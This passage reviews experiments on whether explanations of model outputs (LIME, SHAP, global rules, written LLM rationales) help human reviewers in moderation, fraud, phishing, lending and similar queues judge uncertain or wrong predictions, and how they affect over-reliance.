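Content moderators have a queue much like the retailer's. Software removes the posts it classifies with high confidence, and people judge many of the others. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, asked 25 professional moderators at Snapchat to judge 2,400 posts each. The moderators saw a third of the posts with no explanation, a third with the rule that the post seemed to break, and a third with the relevant words marked with labels such as "target".

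The marked words saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of their usual time, with no change in accuracy. The rule saved no time, and most moderators said they read it only when in doubt. Moderators can check marked words as quickly as factory workers can check a heatmap because the evidence is in the post itself.

However, people wrote these explanations. Calabrese and colleagues avoided machine-made ones because the best available model performed too poorly, and they arranged for 80% of the explanations to be correct. The trial therefore measures what a very good explanation method could achieve, and LIME might do much worse.

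Security analysts also sort through mostly harmless alerts. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) tested four displays on 12 analysts and 12 students. They classified 65% of alerts correctly when they saw only the model's confidence, 71% with a short written reason, 78% with a counterfactual and 82% with confidence plus an optional written reason. These differences are large, but each person judged only four alerts per display, and the results do not separate the analysts from the students. Participants also found the counterfactuals the most tiring.

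A larger trial shows what can happen when software gives a convincing reason for a wrong answer. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails reported as phishing (attempts to trick people into giving away passwords or money). The trial randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups, including one that saw the software's verdict with a short reason and one that worked without the software.

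For each analyst, Bono included one dangerous email that the software called harmless, with a plausible reason taken from a harmless email. Analysts who saw the verdict and reason missed the danger 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those without the software. When the software wrongly called a harmless email dangerous, the two groups made about the same number of mistakes. The analysts seem to have checked the software's verdict carefully when it called an email dangerous, but accepted it when it called an email harmless.

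The trial cannot show whether the reason or the verdict misled them, because no group saw a verdict without a reason. The third group saw only a queue with the suspicious emails at the front. Bono estimates that prioritising the queue produced about 80% of the gain in threats found per minute, and the verdicts and reasons together produced the rest.

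## Do people judge uncertain predictions better with local or with global explanations?

None of the fraud experiments included a global attribution. Researchers have compared local and global explanations in other tasks, mostly with lay participants, and the results do not show that either kind helps people judge uncertain predictions better. Local explanations led people to accept more of a model's correct answers, but their effect when the model was both unsure and wrong is much less clear.

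### Loan and hiring decisions

The most direct comparison is *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025), which reanalyses two online experiments. Of the 242 participants, 146 judged loan applications and 96 judged job applications. Each saw the applicant's details, the model's recommendation, its stated confidence and an explanation, then accepted or rejected the applicant. Some participants got a local explanation, which listed features and their contributions. Others got a "model-centric" explanation, which summarised how the model behaves in general.

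In the 1,066 decisions where the model was right, local explanations multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.46 (*p* = 0.03). The odds are the chance of a correct decision divided by the chance of a wrong one. The published coefficients imply these rates of correct decisions:

| Model's stated confidence | Model-centric explanation | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 49.3% | 58.7% |
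| High | 73.3% | 81.0% |

The gain is eight or nine percentage points, although the paper's text puts it at about 6%. It was similar at both confidence levels.

This is weaker evidence for local explanations than it looks, because when the model is right, a correct decision is one that agrees with the model. If an explanation persuaded people to accept every recommendation, they would score 100% on these cases and 0% on the rest. Testing whether local explanations improve judgement also requires looking at the cases where the model was wrong.

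### When the model is wrong and unsure

For those cases, Cau and Spano analysed only the 133 decisions in which the model was wrong and its stated confidence was low. They also used six questions to divide participants by *need for cognition*, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

Among people with a low need for cognition, those who saw local explanations copied the model's wrong answer less often, but the opposite was true among people with a high need for cognition. Cau and Spano suggest that people with a low need for cognition benefit from concrete detail, while those with a high need think harder about the explanation and end up rationalising the model's mistake.

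For this result, the percentages in the paper's text do not match those that its printed coefficients imply for hiring decisions, the baseline in its results table.

| Need for cognition | Explanation | Wrong answers copied, according to the text | Wrong answers copied, from the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Model-centric | 28% | 81% |
| Low | Local | 11% | 62% |
| High | Model-centric | 17% | 67% |
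| High | Local | 24% | 80% |

One possible reason is that people copied the model much less in the loan task and the table omits the coefficient for this difference. Starting from 28%, the printed odds ratios would give 13%, 16% and 27% for the other three rows, which is close to the figures in the text.

Whether local explanations help people with a high need for cognition depends on whether the coefficients or the text is correct. Suppose a model is right about 50 of 100 uncertain cases. Going by the low-confidence row of the first table, local explanations would add about five correct decisions among those 50. Among the 50 the model gets wrong, people with a low need for cognition would get about nine more right on either set of figures. People with a high need for cognition would get about seven more wrong according to the coefficients, but only three or four more according to the text.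 Over all 100 cases, they would do slightly worse with local explanations if the coefficients are correct and slightly better if the text is.

Both sets of figures could also be due to chance. The two groups' responses to local explanations differed significantly (*p* = 0.041), but neither response was significant by itself. The *p*-value was 0.10 for the drop in copying, and a rough calculation from the printed standard errors gives about 0.2 for the rise. If the 133 decisions were spread evenly, each row of the table would be based on about 33. Reliably detecting a rise from 67% to 80% would take about 170 decisions with each kind of explanation.

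The number 133 is puzzling because each loan participant judged two applications on which the model was wrong and unsure, so 146 people should have produced 292 such decisions in the loan task alone. A label in the results table suggests that the analysis kept only people with especially high or low need for cognition, but the methods section describes a median split, which would keep everyone.

The original experiments give further reason to doubt this effect. Neither the loan study (*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano, 2025) nor the hiring study (*The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cau and Spano, 2025) found a significant difference in accuracy between people with high and low need for cognition. The hiring study also found no significant difference in accuracy or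 over-reliance between kinds of explanation. In the loan study, feature-based explanations did not make people more accurate than the other displays did. Because the effect appears only after combining the two studies and selecting a small part of the data, it needs a new experiment to confirm it.

### How global were the global explanations?

The loan experiment did not compare local with global explanations. Its local explanations came from SHAP, and its "model-centric" ones were anchors, if-then rules that also explain single cases.

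The hiring experiment may have compared a local explanation with one that combined local and global accounts. The reanalysis describes the model-centric display as global rules or descriptions of the model's behaviour, but none of the four kinds of explanation listed in the original study's abstract is purely global. One was local, one combined local and global accounts, one gave statistics about the training data, and one was a hybrid. Participants also had to request the explanation, so some may have decided without reading it.

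The odds ratio of 1.46 therefore compares a list of feature contributions with a mixture of other displays. It is evidence that people agree with a correct model more often when they see such a list, but it provides little information about a global ranking like the one in the lens example.

### The effect of stated confidence

The model's stated confidence influenced people more than the kind of explanation did. When the model was right, high confidence multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.83. With a model-centric explanation, the chance of a correct decision rose from 49% to 73%.

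In the loan task, however, the model's confidence did not indicate whether it was right, because Cau and Spano balanced each participant's eight applications so that the model was wrong on half of the high-confidence ones and half of the low-confidence ones. Someone who followed the confident recommendations and ignored the others would have done no better than guessing. In normal use, a well-calibrated model is right more often when it is more confident, so people who respond to its confidence should benefit.

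"Low confidence" also meant different things in the two tasks. For hiring, it was a probability below 0.55, which is close to even odds. For loans, it was a score below 44.3 out of 100, which Cau and Spano calculated from entropy, a measure of how evenly the model's probability is spread between the two outcomes. If the score is 100 for certainty and zero for an even split, 44.3 corresponds to a probability of about 87%. A participant who saw "44" could easily have thought the model was more likely wrong than right.

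The hiring task's uncertain predictions resemble the retailer's orders most closely, because the model in that task really was close to undecided. The retailer's analysts, however, get no recommendation to copy.

### Recruiters and medical staff

Two comparisons involved people who do this kind of work. In *Explained, yet misunderstood* (Kalff and Simbeck, 2025), 410 human resources managers in Germany looked at a mock-up of recruiting software that ranks job candidates. They first saw the ranking without explanations, and then with one of three additions:

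- *Important features* named what had influenced each candidate's rank, such as expected salary and work experience. Unlike LIME's bars, they showed neither the size nor the direction of the influence.
- *Ranking criteria* gave the model's general rules, such as more than five years of experience and an expected salary below €50,000.
- *What if?* gave a counterfactual for each candidate, such as a salary expectation that would lower their rank.

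The managers then judged five statements about the display by answering "yes", "no" or "you can't tell", so guessing would score about 1.7 out of five. The table shows average scores with and without the first two additions.

| Manager's AI literacy (self-rated) | Important features (local) | Ranking criteria (global) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.73 → 2.17 |
| Medium | 2.75 → 2.95 | 2.68 → 2.20 |
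| High | 1.98 → 3.35 | 2.48 → 2.04 |

The global criteria significantly lowered scores at every level of AI literacy, while the local features significantly raised them only for managers with high literacy. Those managers had started unusually low compared with the other two high-literacy groups, which averaged 2.29 and 2.48 without explanations. Measured from that level, the gain would be about one point instead of 1.4.

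All three additions also made the managers rate the display more highly, including the one that made them understand it less. An organisation that asked its reviewers which display they found helpful could therefore choose one that misleads them.

Kalff and Simbeck tested whether managers could understand the display, not whether they chose better candidates, and did not vary the model's confidence. An explanation is unlikely to improve the decisions of a reviewer who misreads it, so the result is some evidence against global criteria. But those criteria were a short list of rules, and a ranked bar chart of features might be easier to understand.

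The second comparison included actual decisions. Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023), in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, asked 41 medical practitioners to use a mock-up that recommended, sometimes wrongly, confirming or rejecting prescriptions. Lu's *Clinical decision support* describes the explanations in this task as local, global, counterfactual or based on similar examples. The practitioners' views on whether an explanation helped them trust the system appropriately depended on its kind and on whether the display suited their job. These are opinions, and the recruiting study shows that people's opinions of an explanation can differ from its actual effect.

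### People can prefer an explanation they misread

*Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap between preference and understanding. Its 49 lay participants saw predictions of heart disease risk from small decision trees. The local explanation gave the one rule that put the patient at high risk. The global explanation listed every rule in the tree that leads to high risk and named the one that applied to the patient.

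Participants rated local and global explanations about equally overall, but when the researchers grouped participants by their answers, 38 of the 49 fell into groups that rated global explanations highest. Yet participants made more mistakes with global explanations when they marked which features the model used. They misjudged 19% of features with the simpler tree and 30% with the larger one, compared with 7% and 13% for local explanations. With a SHAP list, the baseline, they misjudged 12%.

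Part of this gap comes from the test itself. After a local explanation, the correct answer was the few features in one rule, but after a global explanation it was every feature in the tree, so people had more to remember and more chances to make a mistake. A fraud analyst with a global ranking would need to work out which of the 111 features mattered for the order on the screen, rather than remember them all. This experiment did not test whether people can do that.

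### Showing both

A reviewer might do best with both local and global explanations if the two answer different questions. Radensky, Downey and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, using software that recommends research papers. A local explanation showed two to four terms that had led to one recommendation. A global explanation showed the 80 terms that mattered most to the recommendations overall.

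In the first experiment, with 30 computer science researchers, people who had both local and global explanations felt more able to explain how the system should improve than people who had only global (*p* = 0.015) or only local ones (*p* = 0.030). Neither difference was significant after correction for the many outcomes the study tested. The results are also people's ratings of their own understanding, not a test of it.

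A second experiment with 30 researchers, meant to confirm the result, found no significant difference. The kind of explanation also made no significant difference to how well people spotted irrelevant recommendations or predicted which relevant papers the system would rank too low.

For one topic, the system was supposed to find papers about misinformation on social media but had learned to favour papers about Covid. A global list made this fault easy to see, and people who had only that list identified the unfairly ranked papers faster than people who also had local explanations. This fits the earlier argument that global attributions suit people looking for faults in a whole model. However, the timing result comes from only 22 people, and a follow-up with time limits found no clear advantage for any display.

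The retailer's analysts would also spend time on a second chart for every order, even though the global chart would never change. They could learn the global chart once in training instead.

### Which tasks gain from global explanations

Ziadeh and Knoche tried to explain why studies disagree about global explanations. They concluded that global explanations help when people use tables of data to predict an outcome, because the link between the data and the prediction is hard to see. When the evidence is a text, people can read it and decide for themselves, so a global explanation only adds work. By this account, global explanations should help a lender's reviewers more than they help content moderators.

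This pattern is plausible but closer to a hypothesis than a finding, because it rests on only four studies and the survey describes them inconsistently. The survey cites one study as evidence both that global explanations help and that they have no effect. Its overview table also lists one of the two supposedly text-based studies as using numerical and categorical data.

Fraud review does not fit neatly into the survey's categories either. A lender predicts whether someone will repay, while a fraud analyst judges something that has already happened but that the data only partly reveal. Ziadeh and Knoche call the second kind of task "inferential" but do not say whether global explanations help with it.

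They also report that people rely more on a model and its explanations when a case falls in the middle or the evidence conflicts, and may ignore both when the answer looks obvious. People reviewing edge cases are therefore likely to use whatever explanation they get, so a misleading one does more harm there than in easy cases.

No experiment appears to have compared LIME with a global attribution on uncertain cases. The results for SHAP-style charts may not apply to LIME, even though its bars look similar. If LIME keeps showing the same feature, as it did in the 2021 fraud experiment, analysts may get little more from it than from a fixed global ranking.

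## Do explanations help people notice that the model is wrong?

LIME explanations have helped people notice that a whole model is faulty. There is much less evidence that explanations help people notice when a model is wrong about one case. In most experiments on single decisions, explanations either changed little or made people agree with the model more often, whether or not it was right. The main exceptions involved tasks in which people could use the explanation to check the model's answer.

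### Spotting a faulty model

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on people in three ways. The first test used the two newsgroup classifiers described earlier, the original and the cleaned version. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. They saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for up to six messages, with up to six words per explanation, and said which one they thought would do better in the real world.

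The researchers tested LIME and a simpler explanation method. They used each to explain messages picked either at random or by a version of SP-LIME's selection rule, and tested each of the four combinations with 100 participants. Participants were good at identifying the cleaned classifier in all four, and did best with LIME explanations of messages chosen by the rule. No group chose between the classifiers without explanations, so the test doesn't measure how much the explanations helped.

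In the second test, ten participants read explanations from the original classifier and marked words it should ignore. The researchers retrained one classifier for each participant, showed each new classifier to five more people, and repeated this process once. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of a person's time, and the classifiers became more accurate on the web pages about religion, which none of the participants had seen.

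For the third test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course looked at ten of its predictions. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations.

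| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier to work well in the real world | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as something it might use | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change could come from the second look. The rise from 12 to 25 is probably too large for the second look alone to explain.

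### A bad reason can lead to a right answer

In these tests, people never had to say whether a particular answer was right. The students could see for themselves which animals were wolves, and they learned from LIME why the classifier answered as it did across ten pictures.

Knowing that would not have helped them decide which answers to reject. If five of the ten pictures showed wolves and five showed huskies, the classifier answered "wolf" five times, for four wolves in snow and one husky in snow. If LIME highlighted the snow in all five, a reviewer who rejected those answers because snow is a bad reason would catch one mistake but also reject four correct answers.

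Ribeiro and colleagues tested trust in single predictions only with the simulated reviewers described earlier, and that test did not measure whether those reviewers noticed wrong answers.

### What the meta-analyses found

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled the results of many experiments. They found no effect of explanations on people's performance compared with showing the model's prediction alone.

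*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, where 1 means two averages are one standard deviation apart.

| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
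| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Showing people an explanation made no significant difference to either kind of comparison. The results varied widely between experiments, though, and Vaccaro and colleagues had too few studies to test whether explanations help with some kinds of AI and not others.

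The last two rows of the table matter for a review band because an organisation sends people the cases its model cannot settle, and people may judge those better than the model does. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are better at deciding when to trust the model. In one study they cite, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the model 73%, but together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the model 73%, and together they reached only 69%.

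A newer meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), is slightly more favourable to explanations. It found that adding explanations to AI support produced a small additional gain. But studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true effect may be even smaller. The type of explanation alone made no significant difference, so an organisation has little reason to expect that replacing LIME with another method would change its reviewers' results.

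### Single decisions by lay participants

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) asked 300 people to predict either strangers' incomes or whether offenders would reoffend. Each person judged 50 cases with no help, with a model's prediction, or with a prediction and an anchor, the kind of if-then rule described earlier. The models were right about 84% of the time on income and 69% on reoffending.

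Adding anchors to the predictions did not significantly improve accuracy on either task. Participants followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, but anchors did not significantly increase that difference. Of the 100 people who saw only predictions, ten were more accurate than the model, compared with four of the 100 who also saw anchors. Participants learned after every case whether they had been right, while the fraud analysts had no such feedback in their experiments. This result suggests that feedback over a few dozen cases would not have made the explanations useful to the analysts.

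In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) recorded 274 participants' decisions before and after showing them a model's advice, to find out whether the advice misled them. Participants used the advice no better when it came with feature attributions, examples of similar cases, or both than when it was shown alone. Explanations that included examples seemed to make the model easier to interpret, but they also made participants rely more on wrong advice.

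Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. Twenty-seven master's students solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. For each puzzle, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. They then saw an explanation, either a written rationale or a heatmap, and could change their answer again.

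| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made students more accurate but not more confident. Adding the explanation raised only their confidence. When the AI contradicted a student's first answer and was wrong, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from the explanation, but the pattern matches the fraud analysts' higher confidence with LIME.

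### How one explanation can have opposite effects

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons behind such results. Their 200 participants judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000, and could revise each judgement after seeing a model's advice. About half also saw a SHAP chart. The researchers altered some of the model's inputs so that its advice was right only half the time.

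After assessing the twelve cars, participants rated how well they understood the model's reasoning, how competent it was and how responsible it was for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues then estimated how these ratings related to *wrong adoptions*, in which a person drops a right answer for the model's wrong one. SHAP charts made people feel they understood the model better, and that feeling was linked in some ways to more wrong adoptions and in others to fewer.

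| Link between felt understanding and wrong adoptions | Estimated strength |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the model's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the model responsible | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Overall, people who felt they understood the model better were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. They also tended to trust the model more and hold it more responsible, both of which were associated with following it when it was wrong. Among people who trusted the model equally and held it equally responsible, those who felt they understood it better followed it less often when it was wrong.

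These estimates do not establish cause and effect, because the researchers randomly assigned only the SHAP charts. Participants also rated the model after making their decisions, so some may have called it competent because they had already followed it. The published correlations imply that people with SHAP charts made about 0.3 more wrong adoptions over the twelve cars than people without them, but this difference is not statistically significant.

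### Can the reader check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the model's answer. Its example is a model that says whether a maze has a way out. If the model only answers "yes", a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the person can check whether the path crosses a wall. This check can confirm the "yes" but can't disprove it, because another path might exist.

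The standard they apply is *complementary performance*, which means that a person and a model together do better than either alone. They sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed verification:

- In the five where it did, which included mazes and trivia questions, people and models achieved complementary performance every time.
- In 21 of the 24 where it did not, including the 2021 fraud experiment, they failed to achieve it. In the other three they succeeded, but people who saw only the model's answer and its confidence did so too.

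The split is perfect, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were out. All five successes also came from tasks with definite answers, which may be easier for people and models to share for reasons other than verification. The factory heatmaps described earlier also fit the pattern, because workers could compare the marked spot with a faultless board, and they did improve.

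Fok and Weld give two reasons why an explanation that only describes the model's reasoning seldom exposes a mistake. The model can be wrong for a plausible reason, so the reviewer sees nothing amiss. It can also be right for a bad reason, as when it identifies a wolf by the snow in the photo, and a reviewer who notices the bad reason may then reject the right answer. Even a reviewer who avoids this error still has to solve the case from scratch.

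They conclude that fidelity is largely irrelevant to a single decision. That goes too far for LIME, because an analyst who subtracts 85 points from a score is relying on the bar to be accurate. But if the bar only prompts the analyst to look at the card's history, that history is equally informative whether the true influence was 85 points or 40.

### Checking the lens order

In the lens example, the chart with its long bar for "9 minutes since the card's last order" may describe the model perfectly, but a thief's order with the same features would get the same score and chart. The analyst therefore cannot use the chart to verify that this order is legitimate.

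The analyst has to look elsewhere. The card's history shows the matching camera purchase, but a thief might also buy a camera and then a lens. Suppose that 30% of honest orders like this one follow a matching purchase, and 10% of fraudulent ones do. If the risk was 15% to begin with, it becomes

0.15 × 0.10 / (0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.30) = 0.056.

The card's history alone lowers the risk from 15% to about 6%. The analyst could escalate the order to be more certain.

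The chart may still save time by suggesting where to look first. Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree, and expect that a drawing that shows 90% of the path through a maze would help too. Casolin and colleagues describe five studies by Vasconcelos and others which suggest that people weigh the effort of checking a model against the risk of following it blindly. In those studies, people relied less on wrong answers when explanations were easier to understand, and used explanations more when good performance paid more. An analyst with a long queue and no reward for accuracy might look at the red bar without opening the card's history.

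Feature weights can also expose an obvious error. Fok and Weld mention a lung cancer model that highlights something outside the lung. Similarly, an analyst reviewing a fraud queue might see a long bar beside "1,100 km between billing and shipping addresses" when both addresses are on the same street and someone has mistyped a postcode. The analyst can verify that error in seconds and then has little reason to rely on the score.

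Explanations cannot help people notice every error, because some cases are ambiguous. In the earlier example, a thief and a parent place orders with identical recorded features, and an analyst who approves both is wrong about one. By the usual definition, following the model's low score is over-reliance for the thief's order and appropriate reliance for the parent's. Fok and Weld object to grading people by outcomes they could not have foreseen. They would ask instead whether the analyst had good reason to expect the model to do better than the analyst would.

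### Cases unlike the training data

People might have more to contribute on novel cases, where models tend to do worse. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) argue in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* that the usual experiments understate what people can add because the test cases come from the same source as the training data. They compared people's performance on familiar cases with their performance on cases unlike the training data. Their argument fits the later finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that human-AI combinations work best where people are better than the AI.

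Despite this opportunity, explanations did not lead to complementary performance. Fok and Weld list the study's recidivism task among the 21 failures and cite the study as evidence that interactive explanations may reinforce people's biases.

Reviewers need to know that a case is novel before they can use their advantage, and feature weights do not show whether it is. A warning such as "no similar order in the training data" would be more useful, and an analyst could verify it by searching past orders.

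### Written explanations

Large language models can explain an answer in prose, which people find easy to read. Recent results with these explanations are mixed, and the best result comes from a task in which readers could check the reasoning.

In a separate experiment, Cohen and colleagues split 80 students into four groups of 20 and gave each student ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and the researchers chose questions so that six of its answers were right and four were wrong.

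| What students saw | Correct answers | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With the AI's written explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| With an expert's written explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With the AI's probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Students who saw the AI's explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, and only they scored above the AI's 60%. This fits Fok and Weld's account, since a reader can check each step of an argument against the question. Even so, these students left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

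The same kind of explanation did not help with the visual puzzles. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, with 100 students, those who saw written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group with AI help. Those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%, but the differences between groups were not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.055).

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, used tabular data, which is closer to the data in a fraud queue. They asked 320 people to predict incomes or exam results with help from GPT-4o. Written explanations did not improve accuracy, however persuasive they were. People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only its prediction. An exploratory analysis suggests that when people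 saw written explanations, much of their extra agreement with the AI was on wrong predictions.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), written explanations improved decisions, mainly because people followed right advice more often. The 240 participants judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%. People followed right advice 74.6% of the time with explanations, compared with 69.9% without. They overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

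Whether such a change is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. If that share is *a*, then

change in accuracy = *a* × (rise in right advice followed) − (1 − *a*) × (fall in wrong advice overruled).

With *a* = 0.75, the gain is 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3, or about 3 percentage points. If the advice were right only half the time, as it might be on edge cases, and people reacted the same way, the gain would be 1.2 points.

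Mishra and colleagues also tested a display that could have served as a warning, because it showed the AI's conclusions from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, alongside its overall advice. When the two conclusions differed, people did not change their decisions. When they matched, people followed the advice more often, although a match did not make the advice more likely to be right in this experiment. Overall, with this display, people followed right advice 4.9 points more often and overruled wrong advice 6.1 points less often. The result is a net gain of about 2 points for a model that is right 75% of the time, but a net loss of 0.6 points for one that is right half the time.

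### Remedies for over-reliance and their costs

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a display so that people have to think before they accept advice, for example by making them record their own decision before they see the model's answer. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which this reduced over-reliance but took more effort. Fok and Weld add that it can slow people down and leave them less satisfied.

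People who decide before seeing the model's answer still sometimes over-rely on it. In the car price experiment by Matschak and colleagues, participants judged each car themselves first, but over twelve cars they still switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once on average. They switched from a wrong answer to a right one only 0.6 times, so the advice left them slightly worse off. In the three-stage puzzle study, people who were least confident in their first answer switched to the AI's conflicting answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the most confident. Confidence therefore makes people less likely to take the AI's advice, whether it is good or bad.

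If deciding before seeing the LIME chart took an analyst ten more seconds per order, reviewing the 1,470 of every 10,000 orders that fall in the retailer's review band would take about four more hours. Analysts would also lose one possible benefit of the chart, which is using it to choose what to check first.

Marusich and colleagues report that in a 2025 comparison by Bo and others, a permanent disclaimer tended to improve how people relied on a language model, while other measures reduced over-reliance but slowed decisions. Matschak and colleagues propose but did not test several more safeguards, such as reminding users that the final decision is theirs and requiring them to justify any change of mind.

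Showing the model's uncertainty helps only if the figures are informative. In the LSAT experiment, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and students who saw those probabilities did no better than students who saw only its answers.

Another option is to ask people about fewer cases. For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues calculated the accuracy of using the AI's answer whenever its top probability was far enough ahead of the second, and the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when students decided every puzzle while seeing the AI's probabilities. This estimate reuses the students' answers, so a new experiment might find a smaller gain. The rule works much like the retailer's review band, and it doesn't help analysts review the orders that still reach them.
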